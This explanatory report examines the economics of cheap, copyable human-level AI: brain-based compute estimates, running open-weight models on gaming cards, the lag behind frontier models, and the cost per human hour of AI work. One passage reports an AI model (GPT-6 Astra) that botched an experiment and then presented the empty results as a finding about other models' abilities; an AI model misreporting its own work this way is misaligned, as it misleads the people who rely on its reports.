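# Cheap, copyable human-level AI: economic and governance implications

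## What is being supposed, and where does the idea come from?

Human-level AI is software that does cognitive tasks, such as drafting a contract, closing a month's accounts or finding the fault in a program, about as well as a competent professional. Most people who discuss its economic effects picture it as companies sell AI today, as a service that customers rent and that runs in a large data centre. This report instead supposes that the software runs on a computer an ordinary person can afford, and that anyone who has the file can start another copy. Somebody with a few thousand dollars could then own a machine that does a professional's desk work, and could add a second worker by buying a second machine.

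The idea of cheap, copyable human-level AI rests on three suppositions, about ability, price and copying. Each can hold while the others fail, and they have different consequences.

### Ability, price and copying

The scenario assumes that the AI can work to a professional's standard, but that standard is hard to define. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, describes a machine that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse but far cheaper haircuts. If such a machine doesn't count as human-level, AI could put everyone out of work without ever being human-level. If it does count, the definition needs a limit on how much worse than a professional's the AI's work can be.

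A practical answer for office work is to mark the AI's output as an employer would mark an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, did this with tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI. The two leading models they tested met 65% of the marking criteria on average, which the researchers counted as failure because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. AI seems to gain abilities one task at a time, and Epoch did partly hand over the making of basic charts once an Anthropic model could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try.

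Human-level ability alone changes less than one might expect. An AI that matches a good bookkeeper but costs ten billion dollars a year puts no bookkeeper out of work. The price supposition is that an hour of the AI's work costs no more than an hour of a person's, and perhaps far less. If that also holds, bookkeepers' pay comes under pressure everywhere. But if the AI runs only in a few companies' data centres, those companies can monitor how customers use it, turn some of them away and raise the price, and tax offices and regulators know which companies to deal with. The copying supposition is that the AI also runs on machines that individuals own. The companies then can't control all use of the AI, and governments can't tax or regulate all of it through them.

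AI models that can be copied but lack human-level ability already exist. Caktus, a small American software firm, runs two freely downloadable models on its own workstation. *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and Copeland, 2026) gives three reasons: client code stays on the firm's network, some clients forbid outside AI services, and the firm depends less on a supplier's policies. These benefits come from holding the model files and don't require the models to be as good as a programmer.

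### A bookkeeper on a desktop computer

Suppose the owner of a furniture workshop pays a bookkeeper for one day a week, then gives that work to a computer under the desk.

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and if the developer lets anyone download the file, the model is open-weight. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* covers one such model, which has 27 billion weights and comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. The RTX 5090 is a graphics card for gaming computers, with 32 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 54 gigabytes, which is too large for the card. Rounding the weights to half a byte each reduces the model to about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits.

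Having a model's file doesn't guarantee having a useful worker, partly because rounding makes the model less reliable. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, reports from a small software business that endless loops and invented facts show up most when users shrink a model to fit on a consumer graphics card. Some files are far too large to fit even after rounding. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, describes a program that runs a 1.5-terabyte model on a computer with 25 gigabytes of memory, but slowly.

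Running a trained model is called inference, as opposed to training it. Text goes in and comes out in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. An invoice of 300 words is some 400 tokens, so 500 invoices a month come to 200,000. Companies that rent out models charge by the token: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. One reading of the month's invoices would therefore cost $1.60. (The real bill would be several times larger at least, because the software rereads documents, checks its entries and writes out its reasoning, and every token counts.)

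The computer under the desk incurs no such bill, but it is limited by compute, its capacity to perform calculations. Engineers measure compute in operations (FLOP) or operations per second (FLOP/s). A model like this one needs roughly two operations per weight, or about 54 billion in total, for each token (about three quarters of a word).

When the owner starts the model with the workshop's instructions, records and task, that running copy is called an instance. It is an agent if the owner gives it a goal and access to the necessary software, and it works through the steps without further prompting. For example, it might use the accounting program to match October's bank statement to the ledger and list whatever does not match. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for similar chores, such as filling in online forms and updating customer records, although Astra runs on OpenAI's computers, not the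 customer's. A second instance could use the same model file with different instructions to chase unpaid bills. It would need a share of the graphics card's time, or another card.

### Why a costly model can be cheap to run

The workshop's owner pays nothing towards training, because the developer has already spent the money. The other half of the explanation is how much compute training takes compared with running the model. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N weights on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations, while running it takes about 2 × N operations per token. Dividing the first figure by the second cancels N, so a training run uses about as much compute as 3 × D tokens of ordinary work.

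If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, a plausible figure for an open-weight model of this size, training took as much compute as 45 trillion tokens of use. An instance that processes 10 million tokens of bookkeeping a month would take 375,000 years to use that much compute. This estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the later stages of training, in which models practise tasks. Including them would widen the gap between the cost of developing the model and the cost of running an instance.

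None of this guarantees that the model will be cheap to run. The rule gives only the cost per token, and a developer can improve a model's performance by using more tokens, either letting it reason for hours or having it attempt a task a hundred times and keeping the best attempt. Adding weights can also improve performance, but it makes every token more expensive. So the first system that matches a professional may well cost more than any employer would pay.

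Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, pointed out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) that people use "human-level AI" both for a machine that replicates human cognitive behaviour at any cost and for one that does so at the price of a human. The first could come years before the second and ought to be much less exciting economically, yet people picture the two arriving together, apparently because they lack separate words for them. In two well-known surveys, in 2016 and 2022, AI experts estimated when machines would do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", so their forecasts are for ability and price jointly.

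AI Impacts noted that few computer applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests that human-level AI would become affordable soon after it first appeared. But it cautioned against relying on this, since an early system might be much slower than a person as well as more expensive. Better evidence now comes from Epoch AI, which found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If that pace held, an AI that started out a hundred times as expensive as a bookkeeper would match the bookkeeper's price in under four years. But prices fell unevenly across tasks, and the price per token is not the price per finished job. For now, the most capable model is often not the affordable one. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already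 not worth its price for many tasks.

Individual ownership adds a third threshold to Grace's two. For the workshop's owner to own the AI outright, one person must be able to afford the machine it runs on. An AI could cost less per hour than the bookkeeper and still run on chips worth millions of dollars, if thousands of customers shared them.

### From copied brains to twenty watts

The economist Robin Hanson was working out the consequences of copyable workers in the early 1990s. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that writing an intelligent program from scratch would prove very hard, and that engineers would first learn to scan a particular person's brain and run a model of it on a computer. He called the result an upload. It would do what the person could do, and its owner could copy it like any other software.

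In his example, someone offers to lend an uploaded contract lawyer the money to make a copy of herself, including the copy's computer and body, and the copy will repay the loan from its earnings. If she expects those earnings to cover the repayments and still leave the copy a life worth living, she may agree, and may later agree to more copies. A few uploads who reason this way are enough to push contract lawyers' wages down to nearly the lowest that any of them will accept. Many of the previous lawyers lose their work, even though the total number of contract lawyers has grown, and a large share of them are copies of the same person.

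Much of this carries over to AI models. Hanson saw that a copy needs no upbringing or schooling, that the economics of training would come to resemble those of software, and that piracy could be a serious problem. As with software, the seller would recover a large initial cost by charging well above the cost of one more copy. The limit on how low wages can fall carries over less easily. In his story, the wage can't fall below what the lawyer will accept. Someone who starts another instance of a downloaded model negotiates with nobody, so the minimum is the cost of the hardware and electricity.

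Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* later turned the idea into a formal model of growth and wages. In 2008 he gave rough prices in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum: many billions of dollars to build the first such machine, perhaps millions for the first copy, and thousands or less for the millionth. He wrote that firms would train a few machines intensively and copy the best, and that strong security would presumably prevent bootleg copies. Open-weight models depart from this picture because their developers publish the model files themselves. Supposing that anyone can copy a model therefore also requires supposing that someone will keep paying to train models that others may run for free, or that someone will steal them.

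Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, starts from the brain's energy use in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 podcast interview. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which costs a fraction of a cent per hour at electricity prices. Shulman considers what would follow if computers were only as efficient as the brain and could do the work of top professionals on the same power. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. A machine working at that rate for all 8,760 hours of the year would do close to $900,000 worth of work, using a few dollars' worth of electricity a month.

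The brain is good evidence that physics allows cheap human-level intelligence, but it doesn't show when engineers will build it or with what design. Shulman's argument does not require matching the brain's 20-watt efficiency. He points to Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that cost about $30,000 and that he thinks comes close to the brain in operations per second. A worker paid $100 an hour earns that much in 300 hours. The argument depends on whether software can make such a chip as useful as a skilled professional. If it could, the chip would pay for itself within weeks, and people would buy as many as factories could make.

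Shulman also mentions that chips of this kind have plenty of speed but little memory compared with a brain, which matters a good deal for the workshop. A data centre can get round this by spreading one very large model over many chips, up to a thousand in his example, and running it for a great many tasks at once, but a person with one graphics card cannot.

### What the suppositions leave out

Nothing so far requires superintelligence. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves that word for capability beyond that of large groups of top experts combined, and has separate terms for systems that compete with a typical professional or with an expert. The bookkeeping instance only has to compete with a bookkeeper. Even so, Grace observed that any AI with the full set of human skills would be far above the human level in some of them, most obviously arithmetic.

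Capable robots are a separate step too. A workshop could have an AI that does its bookkeeping very well and still need a person to open the post. Shulman expects capable robots to follow because he thinks the main thing holding robots back is the lack of good software to control them.

The economics does not depend on whether the software is conscious, because an employer is paying for the work it does, such as keeping a ledger. Hanson argued in a 2008 article that his conclusions about wages and wealth do not depend much on whether machine workers are legally slaves, free debtors or illegal residents.

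Human-level ability, low price and easy copying could also arrive in different years, and in bookkeeping long before or after they arrive in law. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work in November 2026 and none met the standard it sets for employees, so the supposition about ability does not yet hold for that work. Weaker models can already be copied and run cheaply. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the closed ones in the first part of 2026. Its 2025 comparison found that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best of six to twelve months earlier on benchmarks, though those benchmarks may overstate what small models can do.

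## Could human-level AI run on a computer that one person owns?

No computer runs human-level AI yet, so the evidence that a home computer could do so is indirect. Some of it comes from the human brain, which does professional work and whose computing power researchers can try to estimate. The rest comes from the history of AI models, which shows how long a given level of ability has taken to move from data centres to gaming computers.

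### The brain as a yardstick

Joe Carlsmith studied how much computing power it takes to match the human brain for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) is more likely than not enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. A top gaming card performs about 10^14 FLOP/s at ordinary precision, so reaching 10^15 would take about ten cards.

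The method Carlsmith trusted most counts the signals that cross synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a signal crosses each one between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, for a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought that learning and the brain's other processes probably fit within the same range.

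Another of his methods gave much higher numbers. He took artificial neural networks that predict how the retina responds to images and scaled up their computing needs to the whole brain, which led to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He gave this result little weight, partly because such networks may do far more arithmetic than the retina's job requires. He compares the whole exercise to planning a bridge by studying the only bridge in the area. If 100,000 bricks would reproduce the old bridge, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. (Nor does the count of bricks tell anyone how to build the bridge, and the software may be very hard to create.)

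Arguably, about 10^14 FLOP/s would be enough, which a single gaming card could supply. The lower ends of Carlsmith's ranges look better supported, and the effect of one signal may amount to a few logical ANDs and ORs, or about one operation. Programmers who understood how the brain learns and reasons also would not need to imitate it cell by cell, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it could simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

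The same argument originally put everything an adult has learned at under 100 billion bits, or about 12 gigabytes. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would reach roughly 80 billion. But Kim Peek, an American with an extraordinary memory, reportedly knew some 9,000 books almost word for word, so a safer limit is 100 gigabytes. A gaming card's memory can hold 12 gigabytes but not 100.

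Critics say the single-card estimate overlooks memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can fetch from its memory each second. The brain stores information in the same synapses that do the computing, so it doesn't have to fetch it from a separate memory, as a graphics card does. If a program modelled 10^14 synapses and had to fetch about one byte for each operation, it would need 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090, the top gaming card of 2022, fetches 10^12 bytes a second, so matching one brain's speed would take about 100 of them.

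A human-level program may not need to copy the brain's wiring. A brain may need a thousand synapses to hold one fact that it uses in a thousand calculations, whereas a computer can store the fact once. If a person's knowledge comes to 10 gigabytes, the card can read through all of it 100 times a second. The program may not need to read all of it each time, since people seem to leave most of their memory unused at any given moment, which is why they sometimes need reminding of things they know. If the knowledge comes to 100 gigabytes, it won't fit on the card, and even if it did, the card could read through it only ten times a second.

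The critics answer that compact storage requires more computation, since squeezing knowledge into fewer numbers tends to involve more of them in every calculation. Language models provide a rough test. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, needs about 3.5 × 10^11 operations per token. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s and a tenth of it handles language, it uses about 3 × 10^12 operations for language in a third of a second. So the compact model doesn't appear to need much extra computation, although GPT-3 was also much less capable than a person. Estimates based on the brain make a home machine plausible, but they range from one card to a hundred, so much doubt remains.

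### What one graphics card can do

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of today's models too. A model with 32 billion weights, each rounded to four bits (half a byte), takes up 16 gigabytes, and the graphics card has to read every weight once to write one token. The RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most about 112 tokens, or some 80 words, a second. At two operations per weight, each token takes 64 billion operations, so a card that does 10^14 operations a second could write about 1,500 tokens a second if memory bandwidth were not the limit. More than nine-tenths of its computing power therefore goes unused.

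Programmers can raise the ceiling by having the software guess several tokens ahead and check all the guesses in one pass over the weights. The card's maker, NVIDIA, used this method to get 131 tokens a second from Qwen3.8 27B, the Alibaba model that would do the furniture workshop's books. NVIDIA also advertises more than 200 tokens a second from Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight Meta model whose ceiling would be about 120 without the guessing.

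The card's idle arithmetic capacity also lets it run a second instance at little extra cost. Weights don't change while a model runs, so two instances can share one copy, and the card can use each weight it fetches for both. Each instance needs its own working memory, called a cache, where the software keeps intermediate results for all the text so far. The design that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, publishes for Qwen3.8 27B implies a cache of about 64 kilobytes per token, because 16 of the model's 64 layers keep a growing record and each stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token. An instance with 32,000 tokens of instructions, invoices and notes therefore needs about 2.1 gigabytes. With 13.5 gigabytes of weights and perhaps 2 of overhead, a 32-gigabyte card has room for seven such instances.

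Seven instances together would do almost four times the work of one, rather than seven times, because the card has to read seven caches as well as the weights. It would read about 28 gigabytes for each round of seven tokens, so it could complete about 64 rounds a second and write about 450 tokens in all. A single instance would write about 115 tokens a second, so each of the seven bookkeepers would work at a little over half the speed of one running alone.

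Real setups can fall short of this. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) describes running about 15 agents on a 27-billion-weight model across eight RTX 3090s, gaming cards from 2020 with 24 gigabytes of memory each. That is only about two agents per card, though longer texts or less rounding could explain the difference. Osman had once used the same eight cards to load a single 70-billion-weight model.

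### Models too big for the card

Most of the strongest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their weights are in groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these groups. A dense model, such as Qwen3.8 27B, instead uses all its weights for every token. The total number of weights determines how much memory the machine needs, while the number used for each token determines how much the machine must read and calculate per token.

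GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion weights but uses only 40 billion of them for each token. At four bits per weight, the model takes up 372 gigabytes, but generating a token requires reading only about 20 gigabytes, not much more than for the dense 32-billion-weight model. This design suits computers with plenty of fairly slow memory better than gaming cards, which have a small amount of very fast memory. But it makes sharing the model between instances less efficient, because different instances often need different experts.

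NVIDIA and Osman name the machines below for running open-weight models of 2026. The DGX Spark is a small desktop computer built for AI, and the DGX Station is a much more powerful workstation that goes under a desk.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Size at four bits | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One RTX 5090 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 30 billion | 15 GB | One RTX 5090 |
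| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | 138 GB | Two DGX Sparks or one DGX Station |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 142 GB | One DGX Station |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 GB | One DGX Station or eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards |

One person can own any of these machines, just as one person can own a lorry. But the workshop's owner is looking at machines near the top of the table, while most reports of open-weight models catching up with closed ones are about the models at the bottom.

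### How far behind is the home machine?

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any size. It estimated that an RTX 4090 could hold a model with about 28 billion weights and an RTX 5090 one with about 40 billion, assuming four-bit weights and leaving room for overhead and a cache for about 8,000 tokens. It then fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured the average time gap between the two lines.

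The small models trailed the leading models by about seven months on two exams of knowledge and reasoning, six on a composite index and twelve on a website where users vote for the answer they prefer. In July 2025, for example, a 32-billion-weight model from LG scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. On the voting site, the small models were improving faster than the leaders.

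The four measures overlap because the composite index includes both exams. Epoch warns about the scores because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, supports the warning. It measured how long open-weight models of any size took to match scores that closed models had already reached on 17 benchmarks. The lag was 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public test questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. The longer lag is probably more accurate, because developers can't easily train on questions they haven't seen. However, the team notes that faults at the companies hosting the open models may have inflated it. The team also suspects that the gap is larger on real work, but calls this speculation.

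The results Qwen itself reports are better. It compared its 27-billion-weight model, released in August 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released six months earlier. Qwen's model scored higher on long office tasks (70.7 to 68.2) and operating a computer (84.3 to 72.7), but lower on command-line programming (73.0 to 78.2) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (30.8 to 40.0). If these results carried over to ordinary work, a model running on one gaming card would be about six months behind on long tasks. But Qwen wrote the office test itself, and on a harder set of agent tasks its model succeeded at the first attempt only a fifth of the time.

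The exam result may point to a lasting weakness, since a model with fewer weights can store fewer facts. Osman says that Qwen's previous 27-billion-weight model beat a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, but the larger one still did better in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. A bookkeeping agent could look up some of the facts it lacks, but only if it detects that it lacks them.

Much larger models also fall further behind on long tasks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the closed models on narrow computer-security tasks and seven on longer exercises. Its successor, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months on security work in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Composite indexes tend to give smaller gaps. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2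 level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

People who use these models for work disagree about how much the remaining gap matters. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, capable of many of the programming and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* likewise places that model roughly at the frontier on programming benchmarks for agents. But Interconnects has also found that open-weight models are less robust in use, that they handle long texts less well, and that their agents need restarting more often. Frequent restarts are a serious problem for an owner who wants the machine to do the accounts overnight without supervision.

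None of the GLM models fits on a gaming card. Osman, whose company helps customers run their own models, expects a model that runs on one RTX 5090 to match GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and calls that conservative. On AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was comparable to closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, so if Osman is right, models that run on a gaming card would be roughly two years behind the frontier. Qwen's scores suggest a gap of only six months. The two-year estimate seems safer for planning around unsupervised work, because it starts from a model that outsiders have tested on long tasks.

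### What could keep the frontier out of homes

The standard of work expected of a professional stays roughly the same while the best AI models improve. If home machines continue to lag data-centre models by one or two years, they should meet that standard within a year or two of a data-centre model doing so, provided developers keep publishing model weights and doing so remains legal. The lag could grow if the abilities that matter require very large models or very long answers.

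The largest models are getting larger. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is by far the largest open-weight model (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At four bits per weight, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of an RTX 5090. Memory on top gaming cards grew only from 24 to 32 gigabytes between the last two generations, and memory chips are now scarce.

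However, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer weights. Osman cites a study of 51 open models in which the number of weights needed for a given level of performance halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, going from GLM-5.2's 744 billion weights to the 40 billion that fit on the card would take a little over four halvings, or about 15 months, which is close to his forecast. But the study measured performance on exams and short programming problems, and nobody knows whether the trend holds for weeks of unsupervised office work.

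Long answers are harder to shrink. Epoch AI found that the average output of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, was growing fivefold a year. Qwen recommends allowing its 27-billion-weight model up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning on agent tasks. Using all of them would take 33 minutes at 131 tokens a second, and the cache would grow to about 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the card can hold alongside the weights and overhead. If a hard problem needed a hundred such attempts, a data centre could run them in parallel and finish in about half an hour, while the desktop computer would have to run them one at a time and would need more than two days.

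## What would an hour of AI work cost compared with a person's?

AI companies charge by the token and bookkeepers charge by the hour, so their prices can't be compared directly. Dividing the cost of getting a finished, acceptable piece of work from the AI by the hours a competent person would need for the same piece gives the AI's cost per human hour. If an AI costs $20 to reconcile accounts that would take a bookkeeper two hours, it costs $10 per human hour, however long the software runs.

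Most published figures cover only the cost of one attempt, leaving out failed attempts and the time a person spends checking the work. That cost is still the place to start, because it is the part that cheap hardware and falling token prices can reduce.

### An owned bookkeeper and a rented one

Suppose an AI agent reads 1 million tokens, including rereading, and writes 50,000 to do an hour's worth of the furniture workshop's bookkeeping. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so the attempt costs $8 for reading and $2 for writing, or $10 in total. A bookkeeper might cost the workshop $40 for that hour.

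Most of that bill is for text the model reads, and software can reduce it by having the supplier store text the model has already processed. In *TasteVal*, a test of how well models design experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) cut one agent's bill to about a fifth this way, with no change in its measured performance.

We assume that the home machine, a computer with an RTX 5090, costs $6,000, lasts four years and draws 800 watts while working, and that electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. The $6,000 is a round number because graphics card prices change a lot. Qwen3.8 27B writes about 115 tokens a second on this card, so writing 50,000 tokens takes seven minutes. Reading is faster because the card can process many tokens in one pass over the weights. At 54 billion operations per token and 10^14 operations a second, reading a million tokens takes nine minutes. The whole job takes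 about 16 minutes and uses 4 cents of electricity.

The purchase price adds $1,500 a year, and the amount this adds to each hour of work depends on how much the computer is used. If it only replaces the bookkeeper's one day a week, it does 416 human hours of work a year, at about $3.65 per hour. If the owner had enough work to run it day and night, it would do about 32,000 human hours of work a year, at about nine cents per hour. Even if the computer cost twice as much and replaced only the one day a week, the workshop would pay about $7.25 per human hour.

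The home model is also weaker than the rented one. Signal65, a commercial test lab, ran several models on tasks from five office roles and calculated how many correct results $100 would buy. It would buy 41 from Fable 5.1 and 1,295 from Qwen3.8 27B. Signal65 describes Fable's extra cost as the price of removing the last seven failures per hundred tasks, which may be worth paying if a failure means sending $30,000 to the wrong supplier.

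### Does harder work cost more per hour?

The best-known measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as how long a human expert takes on tasks that an agent completes half the time. These horizons have grown exponentially for years. If the cost of reaching them has grown even faster, the trend shows what AI can do at any price, but little about what an employer would pay for.

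In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated hourly costs from a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against the spending allowed per task. He divided the spending by the horizon. Each model has what he calls a sweet spot, the level of spending at which its hourly cost is lowest. Beyond that point, extra spending extends the horizon less and less, until the curve is nearly flat.

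At the task lengths where they are cheapest per hour, the models cost from $0.40 an hour (xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). A human software engineer on the same chart costs about $120 an hour. The models' hourly costs rise steeply as tasks approach the longest they can manage. Grok 4's rises from $0.40 to $13. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 costs $350 an hour and still fails half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord took as moderate evidence that the price of the best performance is rising exponentially.

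He was cautious about the highest numbers. METR had only estimated the prices for OpenAI's models, based on the prices of o1, an older and expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower. The chart also covered few models.

Another analysis of METR's data reaches the opposite conclusion. When frontier models succeed on tasks close to their own horizon, the tokens cost roughly 3% of what a person would have cost, and that share has not risen from one model to the next. The analysis also recalculates the horizon, counting a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the human price. Since 2024 the horizon has doubled about every three months, whether spending is unlimited or capped at 1/32 of the human price.

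GPT-5 shows why the methods disagree. It typically spends $1.29 when it succeeds on a task of one to two hours. But its time horizon reaches that range only if METR's agent can spend more than $10 on any one task, because the horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, and expensive successes on much longer tasks raise it. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

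The reply seems right on this point, since an employer with a two-hour task doesn't have to pay for a four-hour one and can stop any agent that runs past a limit. But the 3% leaves out failures, and the long tasks that a model completes are probably cheaper than others of the same length. Adding the failures back raises the figure for models such as o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, though it stays well below the human cost. The analysis also relies on a guess about how many of each run's tokens the model read and how many it wrote, and it can't give a cost for work that the model never completes. METR (2026) makes the same point about any measure of the spending needed to reach a fixed score, which is finite only if the model can reach that score.

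Some users run agents well beyond the point where they are cheap. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top AI researchers run up coding-agent bills of up to $23,000 a day. At Ord's rate, that would pay 24 software engineers for eight hours, although one bill may well cover many agents.

### The budget at which a person becomes cheaper

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a direct measure called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person, each given that amount to improve something, achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person with a smaller budget but less with a larger one.

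METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight data-centre chips. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and had an AI model estimate the effort behind all the entries. It concluded that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let AI models work on the March 2026 record on their own, spending up to $10,000 on a run over five days.

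GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR reran their programs, so their expenditure horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and had the highest horizon of the group, $3,300. METR put the total human effort on the contest at about $250,000, so even the best agent was cheaper than people for only a small part of the work.

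The dollar figures depend heavily on the guess about human effort:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

There are other reasons for doubt. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs. Many were probably wasteful, though METR doubts that a more economical setup would have changed the horizons much. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only some of the agents' changes, which accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Finally, METR tested agents working alone, while most researchers work with them.

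Even if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, ten such agents don't beat a person on a $10,000 budget. According to METR, this is because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once one agent has found those, a second finds little left, while the person can go on to other kinds.

METR tested only older models, not the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Newer cost figures come from Jaffe and Sherburn, who published results on eight AI research problems in October 2026. Either the model or a human expert chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent carried them out. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and a run with an expert cost $9,123, including chip time and a salary of $119 an hour. The expert's cost implies roughly 75 hours of pay, so the model's run cost a little under $4 for each hour the expert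 worked.

Opus 5.5 also did better work, needing less than half the computing time to match the best expert on each problem, although the margin of error runs from barely more efficient to more than four times as efficient. The newer model must explain part of the contrast with METR's result. But METR's agents also started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, while Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new problems and chose ones with quick, reliable scoring. When they hid the scoring from two older models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though four problems are too few to be sure of this drop. Some of a bookkeeper's work can be scored this way, such as making the ledger agree with the bank statement, but deciding whether a customer's excuse for late payment is believable can't be.

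### Failed attempts, checking and rework

If an engineer would charge $240 for a two-hour task and an AI attempt costs 3% of that, or $7.20, the AI appears to cost $3.60 per hour of human work. But if each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the AI will need two attempts on average, which doubles the cost to $7.20 per hour of human work.

Somebody also has to check which attempts succeeded. If the engineer spends 20 minutes checking each one, at a cost of $40, each attempt costs $47.20 and two cost $94.40. The hourly figure is then $47.20, and the AI's charges make up less than a sixth of it.

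Even this assumes that trying again eventually works. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, then two-thirds of the tasks GPT-5 fails at first are ones it will always fail, and a second attempt succeeds only one time in six. That attempt would cost $47.20 and save an average of $40 of the engineer's time, so the employer does better to give the task to the engineer after one failure.

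| What the employer pays for | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|
| One attempt by the AI, whether or not it succeeds | $3.60 |
| Attempts until one succeeds, with free checking | $7.20 |
| Attempts until one succeeds, with 20 minutes' checking each time | $47.20 |
| One attempt and one check, with the engineer redoing the failures | $83.60 |
| The engineer alone | $120 |

If the AI were free, the fourth figure would fall only to $80. Cheaper checking would help far more. When a computer can do the checking at no cost, a second attempt is worth making because it costs $7.20 and still saves $40.

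The AI's break-even success rate is the combined cost of making and checking an attempt, divided by what the person would charge for the whole task. Here that is $47.20 divided by $240, or about 20%. An AI that succeeds less often than that loses money, unless its failures are useful as drafts.

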